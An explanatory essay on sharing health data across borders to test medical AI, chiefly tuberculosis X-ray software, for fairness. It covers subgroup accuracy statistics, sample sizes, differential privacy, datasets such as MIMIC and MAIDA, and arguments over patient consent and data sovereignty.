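# Sharing health data across borders to test medical AI for fairness: the conflict with privacy and data sovereignty

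## How a medical AI system is tested for fairness, and what data the test needs

A medical AI system is software trained on the records of past patients to estimate something about a new one, such as whether a chest X-ray shows tuberculosis or how likely the patient is to return to hospital within a month. Such a system can be accurate on average but inaccurate for one kind of patient. Researchers check for this by comparing its errors between subgroups of patients, such as women, an ethnic group or the patients of one country.

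The comparison requires records from every subgroup, and for a product sold worldwide, many of those patients live far from its makers. Some researchers therefore want hospitals and governments to share much more health data across borders. Others object that sharing puts patients' privacy at risk, bypasses their consent, or takes control and benefit away from the countries and communities that supply the data. The two groups disagree about values and about facts, including technical ones such as which data a fairness test uses, how much it needs, and whether the data has to cross borders at all.

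Unequal accuracy has several causes. *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Ueda, Kakinuma and colleagues, 2023) describes models trained on too few members of a group, such as heart-risk predictors trained mostly on men. Signs of disease can also be harder to see in some groups, as melanoma is on dark skin. And the patients a model is used on can differ from those in its training data. One pneumonia model performed much better on new X-rays from the hospital that had supplied its training data than on X-rays from other hospitals. A developer's own figures therefore tend to overstate how well a product will work elsewhere. The usual remedy is external validation, which tests the model on patients from a hospital or country that supplied none of its training data.

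### One test, from the X-ray to the result

Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis is a good example, because its makers sell it mainly for use in poorer countries and researchers have tested it unusually well. The software scores each X-ray. Whoever runs the screening programme picks a threshold, and people whose X-rays score above it give sputum for a laboratory test. The World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended such software since 2021.

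To test whether software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays is fair, a researcher needs the X-rays, the true diagnosis of each patient, and labels that place each patient in a subgroup. The true diagnosis is harder to get than the X-rays, because somebody has to collect sputum and run a rapid genetic test, grow the bacteria in culture, or both, and most of the people tested turn out to be healthy. If researchers test only some of the people screened, they can't know how many cases the software missed. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, screened 52,835 people in Uganda with a product called qXR, which gives scores from 0 to 1. They did not ask for sputum from the 83% who scored below 0.1, so they had to assume how many of these people had tuberculosis. If 0.1% did, the software caught 79% of all cases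 at the manufacturer's threshold; if 0.3% did, it caught 66%.

The subgroup labels come from questionnaires and medical records. In a draft specification, WHO (2024) asks manufacturers seeking its approval to consider race, age, sex, obesity, smoking, low body weight, HIV, previous tuberculosis and other illnesses, and to provide data from at least two WHO regions.

Once these data are available, the test is mostly counting. In *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025) ran the software CAD4TB on the X-rays of 501 South Africans with tuberculosis and 938 without. At a threshold of 5 on its 100-point scale, the software flagged 453 of the 501, so its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom it correctly flags, was 90%. It also flagged 517 of the 938 people without tuberculosis, a false positive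 rate of 55%. (Medical papers more often give the specificity, which is 100% minus this rate.) At the developer's threshold of 50, sensitivity dropped to 62% and the false positive rate to 10%. Because both rates change with the threshold, a sensitivity figure means little without the threshold and the false positive rate.

The researcher then repeats the count within each subgroup. The fairness gap is the difference in a performance measure between two subgroups. If the software detects tuberculosis in 90% of the men who have it and 85% of the women who do, the gap in sensitivity is 5 percentage points.

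Some gap will always appear by chance, so the auditor runs a significance test. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses a typical procedure. It compares each subgroup with everyone outside it, divides the difference in sensitivity by its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), and checks whether the result, z, is too large to attribute to chance. An auditor who makes twenty comparisons at the usual 5% level should expect about one false alarm, so each comparison must meet a stricter threshold. The paper sets this threshold with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons.

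Tests of this kind have found gaps in accuracy. Worodria, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison*, ran seven products on X-rays from 3,901 people with a cough in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam. Accuracy varied by country and by subgroup. Choosing a separate threshold for each population narrowed the differences, except for people with HIV, people aged 50 or over and people who had had tuberculosis before. Scott and colleagues found lower accuracy in much the same groups in South Africa. They measured the chance that the software scores a random person with tuberculosis above a random person without it, which doesn't depend on a threshold. This was 85% among HIV-negative people and 76% among people with HIV; random scoring would give 50%.

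### Why equal scores on one measure can hide unequal scores on another

Sensitivity and the false positive rate describe how the software classifies patients whose true state is known. A doctor using the software has only a risk score for the patient and needs to know how likely the disease is. Calibration measures how well the scores match that likelihood. In a calibrated model, for example, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the disease. For fairness, this should hold in each subgroup separately.

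qXR's scores are not probabilities, so it would be unfair to hold them to that standard. A given score could still correspond to the same risk in men and women, but in Uganda it did not. The table uses results from Sung and colleagues to show the share of people with a positive sputum test at a few score levels.

| qXR score | Men with a positive test | Women with a positive test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.19 | 14 of 1,042 (1.3%) | 3 of 1,124 (0.3%) |
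| 0.5–0.59 | 9 of 240 (3.8%) | 3 of 181 (1.7%) |
| 0.7–0.79 | 9 of 168 (5.4%) | 1 of 156 (0.6%) |
| 0.9–1.0 | 209 of 789 (26.5%) | 63 of 359 (17.5%) |

Some of these counts are very small, but they all show a difference in the same direction. The researchers estimated that a man reaches a 2% risk at a score of about 0.52 and a woman only at about 0.81. The main reason is that tuberculosis was four times as common among the men.

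Even a better model generally cannot be fair on every measure at once. For example, a test might have a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% in two groups of 1,000 people, where 10% of the first group and 2% of the second have the disease. In the first group, the test flags 90 sick people and 90 healthy ones, so a flagged person has a 50% chance of having the disease. In the second, it flags 18 sick people and 98 healthy ones, so the chance is only about 16%, even though the error rates are the same.

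Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this is no accident of the numbers. They asked for calibration in both groups, the same average score for sick people in both, and the same average score for healthy people in both. The last two conditions are versions of equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates for a model that gives scores instead of a yes or no. The core of the proof is short. Let p be the share of a group that has the disease, y the average score of its sick members and x the average score of its healthy ones. Calibration forces the average score of the whole group to equal p:

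p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, and so x = (1 − y) · p / (1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups while p differs, both equations can hold only when y is 1 and x is 0, which means the model gives every sick person a score of 1 and every healthy person 0. So at least one of the conditions fails unless the disease is equally common in the two groups or the model never errs. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only when one of these two exceptions nearly holds.

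Diseases are rarely equally common everywhere, least of all across countries. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model, tested on perfectly representative data, will usually perform differently in different subgroups, because the subgroups themselves differ. In the Ugandan data, for example, people over and under 40 had tuberculosis about equally often, but 26% of the older people scored 0.1 or more, compared with 9% of the younger, probably because older lungs have more scars and other disease. A higher false positive rate in the older group does not necessarily mean that anyone built the model carelessly.

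Comparing subgroups is still useful because it shows which patients the software misses, whatever the cause. But to tell a faulty model from a difference between populations, researchers have to make the groups comparable, for example by weighting patients so that the age mix is the same in both. This requires more information about every patient. Pfohl and colleagues also warn that subgroup figures can mislead if a hospital's records leave out some kinds of patient, and that this may not be detectable from the records alone.

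### How many patients the test needs

Sensitivity is measured only in patients who have the disease, so the precision of a comparison between two subgroups depends mainly on how many such patients the smaller one contains. Suppose the true sensitivity is 90% in one subgroup and 85% in the other, with n diseased patients in each. The standard error of the difference is √[(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / n]. With 100 diseased patients in each subgroup, the standard error is 4.7 percentage points, about as large as the gap itself. The expected z is about 1.1, well below the 1.96 conventionally required to call a difference statistically significant at the 5% level.

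Luck moves z up and down by about 1 from one study to the next. For it to clear 1.96 in four studies out of five, which statisticians call 80% power, its expected value has to be 0.84 higher than that, or 2.80. Solving for n gives:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 683

So the test needs about 683 people with tuberculosis in each subgroup to detect a 5-point drop. If 2% of those screened have the disease, that means screening about 34,000 people per subgroup. Detecting a larger drop, from 90% to 80%, takes far fewer patients with the disease, about 200 per subgroup. An auditor who makes ten comparisons and applies the Bonferroni correction needs more, nearly 1,160 per subgroup, to detect the same 5-point drop.

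Other published sample sizes differ because they were calculated for different purposes. Scott and colleagues calculated a minimum of 138 cases, which is enough to measure one sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points but far too few to compare two sensitivities. WHO's draft suggests at least 760 cases for each subgroup when researchers assemble patients whose disease status is known. That figure is for comparing software with human readers of the same X-rays at 90% power.

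Few studies, even large ones, come close to these numbers. Sung and colleagues screened almost 53,000 people and got 382 positive sputum tests, 289 from men and 93 from women. Scott and colleagues pooled five South African studies, which screened 52,474 people and found 530 with tuberculosis. Of the 501 whose data the researchers could use, 141 had HIV.

The uncertainty is worse at a single clinic. With 100 diseased patients, a measured sensitivity of 85% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening*, on patients with advanced HIV at one clinic in Maputo, Mozambique, reports a sensitivity of 50% from 116 cases, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 59%. That is precise enough to show that sensitivity was alarmingly low, but 116 cases are hardly enough to compare men with women. *Sensitivity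 and specificity of tuberculosis screening tools in people with diabetes* makes that comparison with even fewer cases. Chest X-ray had a sensitivity of 75% in women and 40% in men, but the confidence intervals ran from 19% to 99% for women and from 5% to 85% for men. Those figures fit a sample in which X-ray detected the disease in three of four women and two of five men.

A small study is more likely to miss a real gap than to show a false one, and a missed gap looks the same as fairness in the results. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) notes that a clean audit result may mean that there is no disparity, that the auditor looked in the wrong place, or that the subgroup was too small, and that the output is the same in all three cases. This is the statistical reason why testers look beyond one hospital, and beyond one country for rarer diseases and smaller groups. Pooling data can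 also introduce confounding. If all the women come from one country and all the men from another, adding more patients will not separate the effect of sex from the effect of place.

### From a named record to an anonymous one

The risk of sharing such records depends on what they contain. An identified record includes the patient's name, telephone number or hospital number. X-ray files usually hold some of these details in a header, and occasionally in the image itself. If the clinic replaces these details with a code and keeps the list that links codes to names, the record is pseudonymised. The clinic can still use the list to find a patient whose result needs action, but anyone else who obtains the list can also identify patients.

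De-identified data consists of records stripped of names and other direct identifiers, and often of exact dates and the names of small places. Someone may still be able to work out whom a record describes, which is called re-identification. Data is anonymous only if nobody can pick out a person by any means they are reasonably likely to use, including matching the data with other sources. People use these terms loosely, and hospitals that say they have shared "anonymised" records have quite often shared records that were only de-identified.

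The labels needed for fairness testing also help narrow a record down to one person. In the Ugandan study, 724 people had had tuberculosis before. Sorting them by sex and year of age leaves an average of only about six people per group. Adding HIV status and place of screening would leave many groups with one person, whom a neighbour might recognise. Removing these labels makes the records safer, but they can then no longer be used to test for fairness.

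Another approach protects what a researcher publishes about the records. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person. It works by adding random noise. Let D and D′ be two sets of records that differ only in one person's record, and let M be the procedure that turns records into a published result. M is differentially private, at a level set by the number ε (epsilon), if for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

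P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

Including one patient's data makes any result at most e^ε times as likely. At an ε of 0.1, that factor is 1.11, so anything an outsider sees would have been almost as likely without that patient's data. At an ε of 1, the factor is 2.7. At an ε of 10, it is about 22,000, which guarantees almost no privacy.

A smaller epsilon gives stronger privacy protection but makes the published figures less accurate. The standard way to publish a count is to add noise with a typical size of about 1.4 divided by epsilon. If a clinic publishes how many women with the disease the software flagged, at an epsilon of 0.1, the noise is about 14 patients. With 683 diseased women, this shifts the sensitivity by about 2 points, which a researcher can accept. With the 93 diseased women of the Ugandan study, the shift is about 15 points, enough to hide any gap worth finding. At an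 epsilon of 1, the error for the same 93 women would be about 1.5 points. The loss of accuracy is therefore greatest for small subgroups, which are the most important ones to measure in a fairness test. The epsilons of several tables about the same patients also add together, so each additional table means more noise in all of them if the overall protection is to stay the same.

The US Census Bureau and some large technology companies already use differential privacy. Buyers can find it hard to judge how much protection a given promise of differential privacy offers, and NIST, the US standards agency, mentions vendors who may guarantee that re-identification will be impossible. NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), to help organisations assess such claims.

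### Data to train a model and data to test it

Arguments about sharing health data often fail to distinguish training a model from testing it, though the two need different data. To train a model, a developer feeds it many thousands of X-rays with their diagnoses, many times over, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores fit the diagnoses. The developer's computers need access to the images. To test a finished model, someone runs each X-ray through it once and records the score, after which the images are no longer needed. Sung and colleagues offer other researchers, on request and for non-commercial use, a de-identified file with the participants' demographic details, X-ray scores and sputum results, which is enough to recalculate the table above. Calculating the gap in sensitivity between men and women takes only four numbers: how many men and how many women had tuberculosis,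 and how many in each of those two groups the software flagged.

The data used to test a model must be separate from the data used to train it for the test to be valid. A model can score well on patients whose data it was trained on because it was fitted to them, so WHO's draft requires evidence from data independent of the training data. Choosing a threshold is also a kind of training. Someone who picks the threshold that works best for a set of patients and then reports the accuracy on those same patients will overstate it. Making all test data public is therefore a practical problem, since developers can train the next version of a product on anything they can download.

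FIND, a non-profit organisation in Geneva that evaluates diagnostic tests, tests companies' tuberculosis detection software without giving them the test images. It runs the software on a library of chest X-rays inside a secure platform. *FIND Validation Platform chest radiography datasets for independent CAD evaluation in tuberculosis* (Arentz and Ruhwald, 2024) describes the library, which holds almost 20,000 X-rays from countries in five WHO regions. In June 2025 WHO approved six tuberculosis products after an assessment on this platform, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025).

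Someone had to agree to let the X-rays in that library leave the studies that first collected them, but they went only to one independent tester. Federated evaluation avoids even that transfer by sending the model to each hospital, which runs it and returns only the counts. The counts will not always be enough. A researcher who wants to know why the software misses people with HIV will probably have to look at the X-rays it misread, and weighting the patients by age or by how advanced their disease is requires more than four columns of data. Still, testing can be done with far less data than training, so the case for sending whole records abroad to check a model for fairness has to start from what that particular test would lack without them.

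## The case for sharing more health data across borders

*Global healthcare fairness* (Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues, 2022) makes the fullest case for sharing more health data and accepting some risk to privacy. Some of its eleven authors work in Uganda, Nicaragua and the Philippines. Others work at the Boston hospital that supplies the records for the best-known open database in intensive care, which one of them, Leo Anthony Celi, helped to build. The Boston authors are therefore also defending their own practice.

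The argument for sharing more data starts with the history of medicine. Doctors everywhere rely on knowledge that came mostly from studies of patients in a few rich countries, typically white men, and professional bodies such as the American Heart Association send guidelines based on it to the rest of the world. Machine learning could correct this, because any country with digital records could learn from its own patients. Large shared datasets have driven progress in the field so far, but each new restriction on sharing makes it more expensive to contribute, and rich countries can pay where poor ones can't. Rules meant to protect privacy would therefore keep patients in poor countries out of the datasets, and models would continue to work best for the people already represented in the data.

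This argument has strong evidence about where health data comes from, but weak evidence about the effects of restrictions on sharing it. Most of the examples concern training models, but a fairness test also depends on data from patients in the places where the product will be used, and the datasets lack those patients.

### Who is missing from the data

This lack of data is usually called health data poverty. *Health data poverty* (Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the inability of individuals, groups or populations to benefit from a discovery or innovation because too little data adequately represents them. Alastair Denniston, an eye doctor and co-author of that paper, had explained the idea a few months earlier in *Leaving none behind in the digital health era* (2020), using the comparison of a satnav that works brilliantly in London or New York but may get you completely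 lost somewhere else.

People can lose out even if nobody uses the faulty model on them. *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities* (Celi, Cellini and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical model that predicts deaths from COVID-19, built only on American patients and offered to doctors in Vietnam. The doctors may trust it and withdraw care because of a wrong prediction, or they may know where it came from and sensibly refuse to use it, in which case only Americans benefit. Refusal is the easier problem to fix, because the model might work well in Vietnam and a test on local patients would be enough to find out.

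*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) is the newest count of who is in the data. It covers models that regulators have approved or hospitals already use, and found 171 studies of such models that reported enough about their patients. Seven of these studies, with 2,031 patients in total, covered more than one country. Of the other 164, 95.1% took their patients from high-income or upper-middle-income countries. The table gives numbers of studies, calculated from the published percentages.

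| Where the patients lived | Studies |
|---|---|
| High-income countries | 102 |
| China | 47 |
| Other upper-middle-income countries | 7 |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 8 |
| Low-income countries | 0 |

Without China, the middle of the table is nearly empty. Almost half the world's people live in the countries in the last two rows.

These figures count each study equally, whatever its size, and the search covered only papers in English up to January 2024. The zero is out of date, since Sung and colleagues published their tuberculosis study from Uganda, a low-income country, in 2025. Chen and colleagues also had to exclude 339 studies of mature models, about twice as many as they kept, because the papers gave too little information about the patients or the results. Some of those patients may well have lived in poorer countries.

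Public datasets, which anyone testing a model would naturally turn to, show the same gap. Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues (2026), in *State of abdominal CT datasets*, reviewed 45 public collections of abdominal scans. About 75% came from the United States, Canada and Europe. Sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia contributed none, and neither did most of the Middle East. (The percentage is of datasets, which vary in size from 20 public scans to more than 9,000.)

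The collections are also less varied than they appear, because researchers keep reusing old scans in new datasets. Of the 47,049 scans listed, only 23,746 are original. One set of 131 liver scans, gathered at seven centres in Europe, Canada and Israel, makes up the whole of one later dataset and 94% of another, so a developer who tests a model on all three is testing it mostly on the same patients.

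Few public imaging datasets include many children. *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence* (Nievelstein, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 181 such datasets in which children made up less than 1% of the patients. About 90% of the world's children and adolescents live in low- and middle-income countries, according to the same paper. But hospitals in rich countries have seldom shared children's scans either, partly because the rules on consent are stricter.

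Older counts found much the same concentration, though people often quote them too precisely. Celi and colleagues looked at clinical AI papers published in 2019 and reported that 40.8% used American data, 13.7% Chinese, 6.7% British and 5.7% German. Their abstract gives the American and Chinese figures next to a total of 7,314 eligible papers, but the team calculated the percentages from 505 papers, which they read and labelled by hand in two random samples. The American share was 48.8% in one sample and 32.7% in the other, a difference of about 3.7 standard errors. That is far too large to be chance, so the sampling or labelling must have differed, and "between a third and a half" is a fairer summary than 40.8%. The United States came first and China second in both samples, and African data were clearly scarce. Only two of the 505 papers used any, one from Zambia and one from South Africa.

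Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020), in *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data*, had already found a similar imbalance within the United States. They examined 56 studies that trained diagnostic models on American patients from identifiable places. Of these, 22 used patients from California, 15 from Massachusetts and 14 from New York, while none used patients from 34 of the other states. Stanford HAI, which published their brief, reports that 71% of the studies used patients from at least one of those three states. Seastedt and colleagues restate this as 70% of the data, which is a different claim because studies vary in how many patients they include.

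The American figures also suggest that restrictions on exports don't fully explain where data comes from. Alabama was one of the 34, even though no national border separates it from Massachusetts and the same federal privacy law applies in both. Data seems to come from wherever research hospitals have the staff to prepare it, and looser export rules alone would not change that.

### The Boston database that others copy

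Seastedt and colleagues hold up the open database MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) as a model. It holds de-identified records of more than 50,000 admissions to the critical care units of one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, over more than a decade. A companion collection, MIMIC-CXR, has 377,110 chest X-rays from 227,835 examinations, according to *FactCheXcker* (2024), along with the radiologists' written reports. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes a version with labels that a developer can train on directly.

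Researchers need approval to download MIMIC, although people call it public. Applicants can be from any country. They must take a course on research with human subjects and sign a data use agreement, in which they promise not to try to identify anyone and to share the code they write for their projects. Sharing the code lets other teams repeat the analysis on the same patients, which is rare in medicine. Once approved, a researcher can copy the records to a computer that the hospital does not control.

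Thousands of papers have used MIMIC, and hospitals elsewhere, including Amsterdam's university medical centre, have built similar databases. The website that distributes MIMIC also carries *VinDr-CXR*, a set of 18,000 chest X-rays taken at two hospitals in Vietnam and marked up by hand by 17 radiologists. So the approach can work outside the richest countries.

In Celi and colleagues' figures, authors at Chinese institutions outnumbered those at American ones, 24.0% to 18.4%, but papers used American data about three times as often as Chinese data. Many researchers outside the United States were presumably studying American patients, probably in part because American datasets are easy to get. This supports sharing, because it suggests that a country that opened its records would attract researchers to its own patients' problems. It also means that open data from rich countries has probably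 added to the imbalance in whose data is used.

*Gender and racial bias unveiled*, a review of 390 studies, found that only 16% of the models drew on accessible open registries. One of the best examples in Seastedt and colleagues' paper, a breast cancer model that combined mammograms from South Korea, the United States and Britain, mainly shows that pooling data helps, and hospitals can pool records under a private contract without releasing them to anyone else.

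MIMIC is a poor test of fairness between countries, since all its patients went to one hospital. Alistair Johnson, one of its developers, acknowledged in a statement reported by Health Imaging that with a single centre, "you're never sure if what you've found is true of everyone". Seastedt and colleagues add that a database modelled on MIMIC might suit poor countries badly. Many of the sickest poor patients there never reach a hospital, let alone an intensive care unit, so such a database would leave them out. Seastedt's team wants primary care clinics, where most people see a doctor or nurse, to get at least as much attention.

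### A few scans from many hospitals

Medical AI Data for All (MAIDA), a project of the Rajpurkar Lab at Harvard Medical School, asks hospitals around the world for about 100 scans each, whereas MIMIC has a great many records from one hospital. HTN's *Journal establishes framework for global medical-imaging data sharing* describes the procedure. A hospital first meets the team and agrees to take part. It then gets approval from its ethics board and signs a data-sharing agreement, using the team's templates. Its staff select and de-identify the scans according to written instructions, then upload them through a link. The team planned to start making the collections public in 2024.

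The project page for Rajpurkar Lab's *MAIDA* gives three reasons hospitals rarely share data: worries about security, the cost of data systems, and software suppliers that make it hard to get records out. Only the first has much to do with privacy. MAIDA's templates and instructions are meant to make taking part cheap for a hospital with no data engineers. At least some hospitals have shared data this way. *ReXamine-Global* (2024), a study of how researchers score AI-written X-ray reports, used data from MAIDA members, with ethics approval and a data use agreement.

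MAIDA began with chest X-rays and three tasks: finding pneumonia in emergency patients, and checking the position of breathing tubes in adults and in newborn babies in intensive care. The breathing-tube tasks show why this kind of collection is useful, and also the limits of a 100-scan sample. Even MIMIC-CXR has few examples, because only 182 of the 2,288 examinations in its standard test set mention a tube. According to the Rajpurkar Lab, between 7% and 15.5% of tubes are in the wrong place. So 100 scans of tubes from one hospital will include about 7 to 16 misplaced ones, if staff don't deliberately select for them. A model that misses most of these clearly doesn't work at that hospital. But a sensitivity of 90% measured on 10 misplaced tubes has a margin of error of nearly 20 points either way.

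Comparing two countries takes far more scans. To detect that a model's sensitivity is 90% in one and 85% in the other, a researcher needs about 683 scans of misplaced tubes from each. If a tenth of tubes are misplaced, each country would have to supply almost 7,000 scans, or 100 each from nearly 70 hospitals. MAIDA can catch a model that fails badly in a particular hospital, which is worth doing, but it would have to be much larger to measure a modest fairness gap between countries.

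Large datasets are much easier to assemble within one country. In 2025 the Rajpurkar Lab and a company, Gradient Health, released 160,000 chest X-ray examinations of more than 109,000 patients. DOTmed's *The Rajpurkar Lab and Gradient Health unveil ReXGradient-160K* (2025) calls it the largest public chest X-ray dataset by number of patients. Its 79 sites all belong to three American health systems.

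### What restrictions cost poor countries

The weakest part of Seastedt and colleagues' argument is the claim that tighter rules would shut poor countries out. They acknowledge that "no data directly supports this at this time". Instead, they cite a 2021 report from an American think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, on the cost of barriers to data flows in general. They reason from this that barriers probably make sending data abroad slower and more expensive, which would favour rich countries.

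That is plausible because much of the cost of legal compliance is fixed, so a hospital with 500 useful X-rays may need the same contracts and ethics approval as one with 500,000. But the figures on where data comes from show who is absent, not why, so they cannot settle the matter. A good test would compare how much data several countries each shared before and after a new law. Neither the paper by Seastedt and colleagues nor the surveys of datasets include such a test.

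Clearer rules might even increase sharing, because a hospital director who doesn't know what is legal will usually refuse to share data. Nievelstein and colleagues, who also want more sharing, complain that regulations on storing health data in the cloud are "restrictive or unclear". They ask for frameworks that specify how data may cross borders and what security it needs.

### How much risk to accept

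Seastedt and colleagues do not claim that de-identified data is safe. They begin with a proof by Cynthia Dwork, the computer scientist who introduced differential privacy, that any useful database can reveal something about an individual that people could not have learned without it. This is because outsiders may combine the database with what they already know. If a database shows that smokers in a town have a high risk of lung cancer, anyone who knows that a neighbour smokes learns that the neighbour is at high risk, even if the neighbour is not in the database. Published averages carry this risk as well as individual records, so a rule that allowed no risk would ban medical statistics along with open datasets.

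They argue that because the risk will never be zero, society has to choose an acceptable level and allow sharing below it. They think the present risk is low because they found very few reports of anyone being re-identified from open health data. They weigh that risk against the harm of medicine that keeps working best for white patients in rich countries.

This is a reasonable way to think about a risk that nobody can remove, and people accept similar tradeoffs with vaccines and cars. But the paper gives no number for the acceptable risk, and it is hard to see what one would measure. It could be the chance that a determined attacker identifies a given patient, or the harm that would follow, which is much greater for someone with HIV than for someone with a broken wrist. Differential privacy at least provides a unit, epsilon. The paper also leaves open which society should decide how much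 risk to accept. A Ugandan patient whose record goes abroad bears the risk at home, while the product may reach patients in Boston first.

Some advocates of wider sharing would reduce the risk to patients by punishing misuse rather than limiting the release of data. They propose heavy penalties for anyone who links open medical data with other sources to identify patients, or who uses health information commercially without consent and not for society's benefit. They would also regulate organisations whose datasets could reveal patients' identities when combined with open data. The appeal is that honest researchers would keep their access, and only people who misuse data would be punished.

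However, a penalty only deters people who expect to be caught, and somebody who matches records on a private computer leaves no trace in the hospital's systems. If that person lives in another country, the patient's own government may have no power to prosecute. By the paper's own account, no central body coordinates standards for data that crosses borders. Punishment also comes after the fact and cannot make a diagnosis secret again. Penalties would probably work best on companies and universities, which have reputations and money to lose.

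### Countries with few digital records

Even a country that wants to share health data may be able to send very little, whatever its rules on exporting data. Seastedt and colleagues report that as many as 2.3 million Filipino families have no electricity. They also report that few clinics in sub-Saharan Africa, including Uganda, use electronic records, because the systems are expensive, power and internet connections fail, and overworked staff are busy with patients. Nievelstein and colleagues report that some hospitals in low-income countries still take X-rays on film, and that others have digital images but too slow a connection to send them.

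Tapera and Mgutshini (2026) came to a similar view in *Between the hype and harm*, a review of work on AI and health in sub-Saharan Africa. In the literature they found, poor infrastructure and the scarcity of African data were among the main barriers. But that literature is thin, since only four of the 23 sources they included were empirical studies and the rest were mostly reviews, commentaries and policy papers.

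Seastedt and colleagues reply that the countries most advanced in digital medicine should help the others collect data, not just export it. They want investment in electronic records, free software for handling and de-identifying data, and a say for groups such as labourers, the urban poor and indigenous peoples in how the data is governed. This answers the objection in principle, but they don't estimate the cost or say which governments should pay. They also suggest that poor countries consider offering foreign technology companies incentives to build facilities there, which would shift some of the bill back to the countries that can least afford it.

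Other schemes try to give the suppliers of data a more definite benefit. RAD-AID, a charity that works on radiology in poorer countries, has set up a non-profit trust to which hospitals can contribute anonymised scans. According to Nievelstein and colleagues, the trust looks for developers willing to give those hospitals the resulting software for free. India is building its own collection, Medical Imaging Datasets for India, which Singh and co-authors present as a way for poorer countries to escape data poverty while keeping control of their data.

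Building more varied international datasets will take years. Celi and colleagues also want more varied data, but they call external validation a "much more practical, short-term solution" and recommend that hospitals test and adjust models on their own patients in the meantime. They point out that the equipment and skills this requires would also prepare a hospital to contribute to international databases later.

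## The case for patient consent and control

Seastedt and colleagues weigh the risk of re-identification against the benefits of sharing, but the objection that patients did not consent holds even if that risk is zero. A woman who tells a clinic in Kampala that she has HIV does so to get treatment, and she has not agreed to let a university or company on another continent study her record. On this view, whoever copies it without her permission wrongs her even if she never finds out, much as someone who secretly reads a diary wrongs its writer.

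A common moral objection to requiring consent is the duty of easy rescue, which *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society* applies to health records. People ought to spare others serious harm when doing so burdens them very little, and sharing a de-identified record places almost no burden on the patient. This duty gives patients a good reason to agree, but it is a weaker reason for not asking them. People also ought to give to charity, but charities still may not take money from their bank accounts. Governments do take money through taxes, but taxpayers can vote them out, whereas a Ugandan patient has no vote over how a hospital in Boston uses their record.

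### What each form of consent lets a patient refuse

Researchers who want to reuse records usually rely on one of five arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the patient learns | What the patient can refuse | Withdrawal once copies are abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | The purpose of one study and who runs it | That study | The patient knows whom to ask, but has to trust them to delete the copy |
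| Broad consent | The general kind of research, but not the future studies | All of it, or sometimes one category, such as commercial research | Stops new releases; the patient may not know who holds the old ones |
| Dynamic consent | Each new use, through a website or app | Each use separately, at any time | Works only if every recipient is connected to the system and obeys it |
| Opt-out | Whatever a letter or public notice explains, if the patient reads it | Usually all research, sometimes with exceptions | Stops new releases only |
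| Waiver by an ethics committee | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | Usually impossible |

Geneva's university hospitals use broad consent, with one form covering past, present and future data. MIMIC, the Boston intensive care database, uses patient data under a waiver of consent. Dynamic consent in theory gives patients the most control, but it suits people who have reliable internet and the patience to keep answering consent requests.

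None of the five can guarantee withdrawal after a hospital has released copies, because the hospital cannot search the computers of everyone who downloaded them. If the hospital de-identified the records and destroyed the list linking codes to names, patients' privacy is better protected, but nobody can tell which record to delete. A developer who has already trained a model on the record would generally have to retrain it to be sure of removing the record's influence. Withdrawal works much better in a secure research environment, where approved researchers analyse records they cannot take away, because there is only one copy to change. Late withdrawal also matters less in a fairness test, where the patient's record adds at most one to a published count.

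### What patients say they would accept

A German survey comes close to testing the objection directly. *Sharing health data for research purposes* (Dotter, Haug and colleagues, 2025) reports on telephone interviews with a random sample of 1,308 adults in June 2022. Interviewers asked which organisations people would give their health data to "if no inference can be made about you". Although that wording rules out re-identification, the answers still depended heavily on the recipient. Of those interviewed, 91% would share their data with German universities and 86% with government health research agencies, but only 51% with universities around the world and about 30% with drug companies. Some people may not have believed the assurance, especially for recipients abroad. Even so, the results suggest that patients care about more than being identified.

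The exact percentages should be treated with caution. In another German survey, *Health data sharing in Germany*, 43% would share their data with public research institutions, less than half the figure for universities in the first survey, and 29% would share it with private ones. Two-thirds were unwilling to share with technology companies. Willingness also depends on the kind of data. *Advancing artificial intelligence ethics in health and genomics* reports that 73% of South Koreans surveyed would provide their medical records for future medical AI, but only 64% would provide their genetic data. People also prefer to be asked first. *Enabling secure and self determined health data sharing and consent management* cites a preference of 88% to 12% for opt-in over opt-out.

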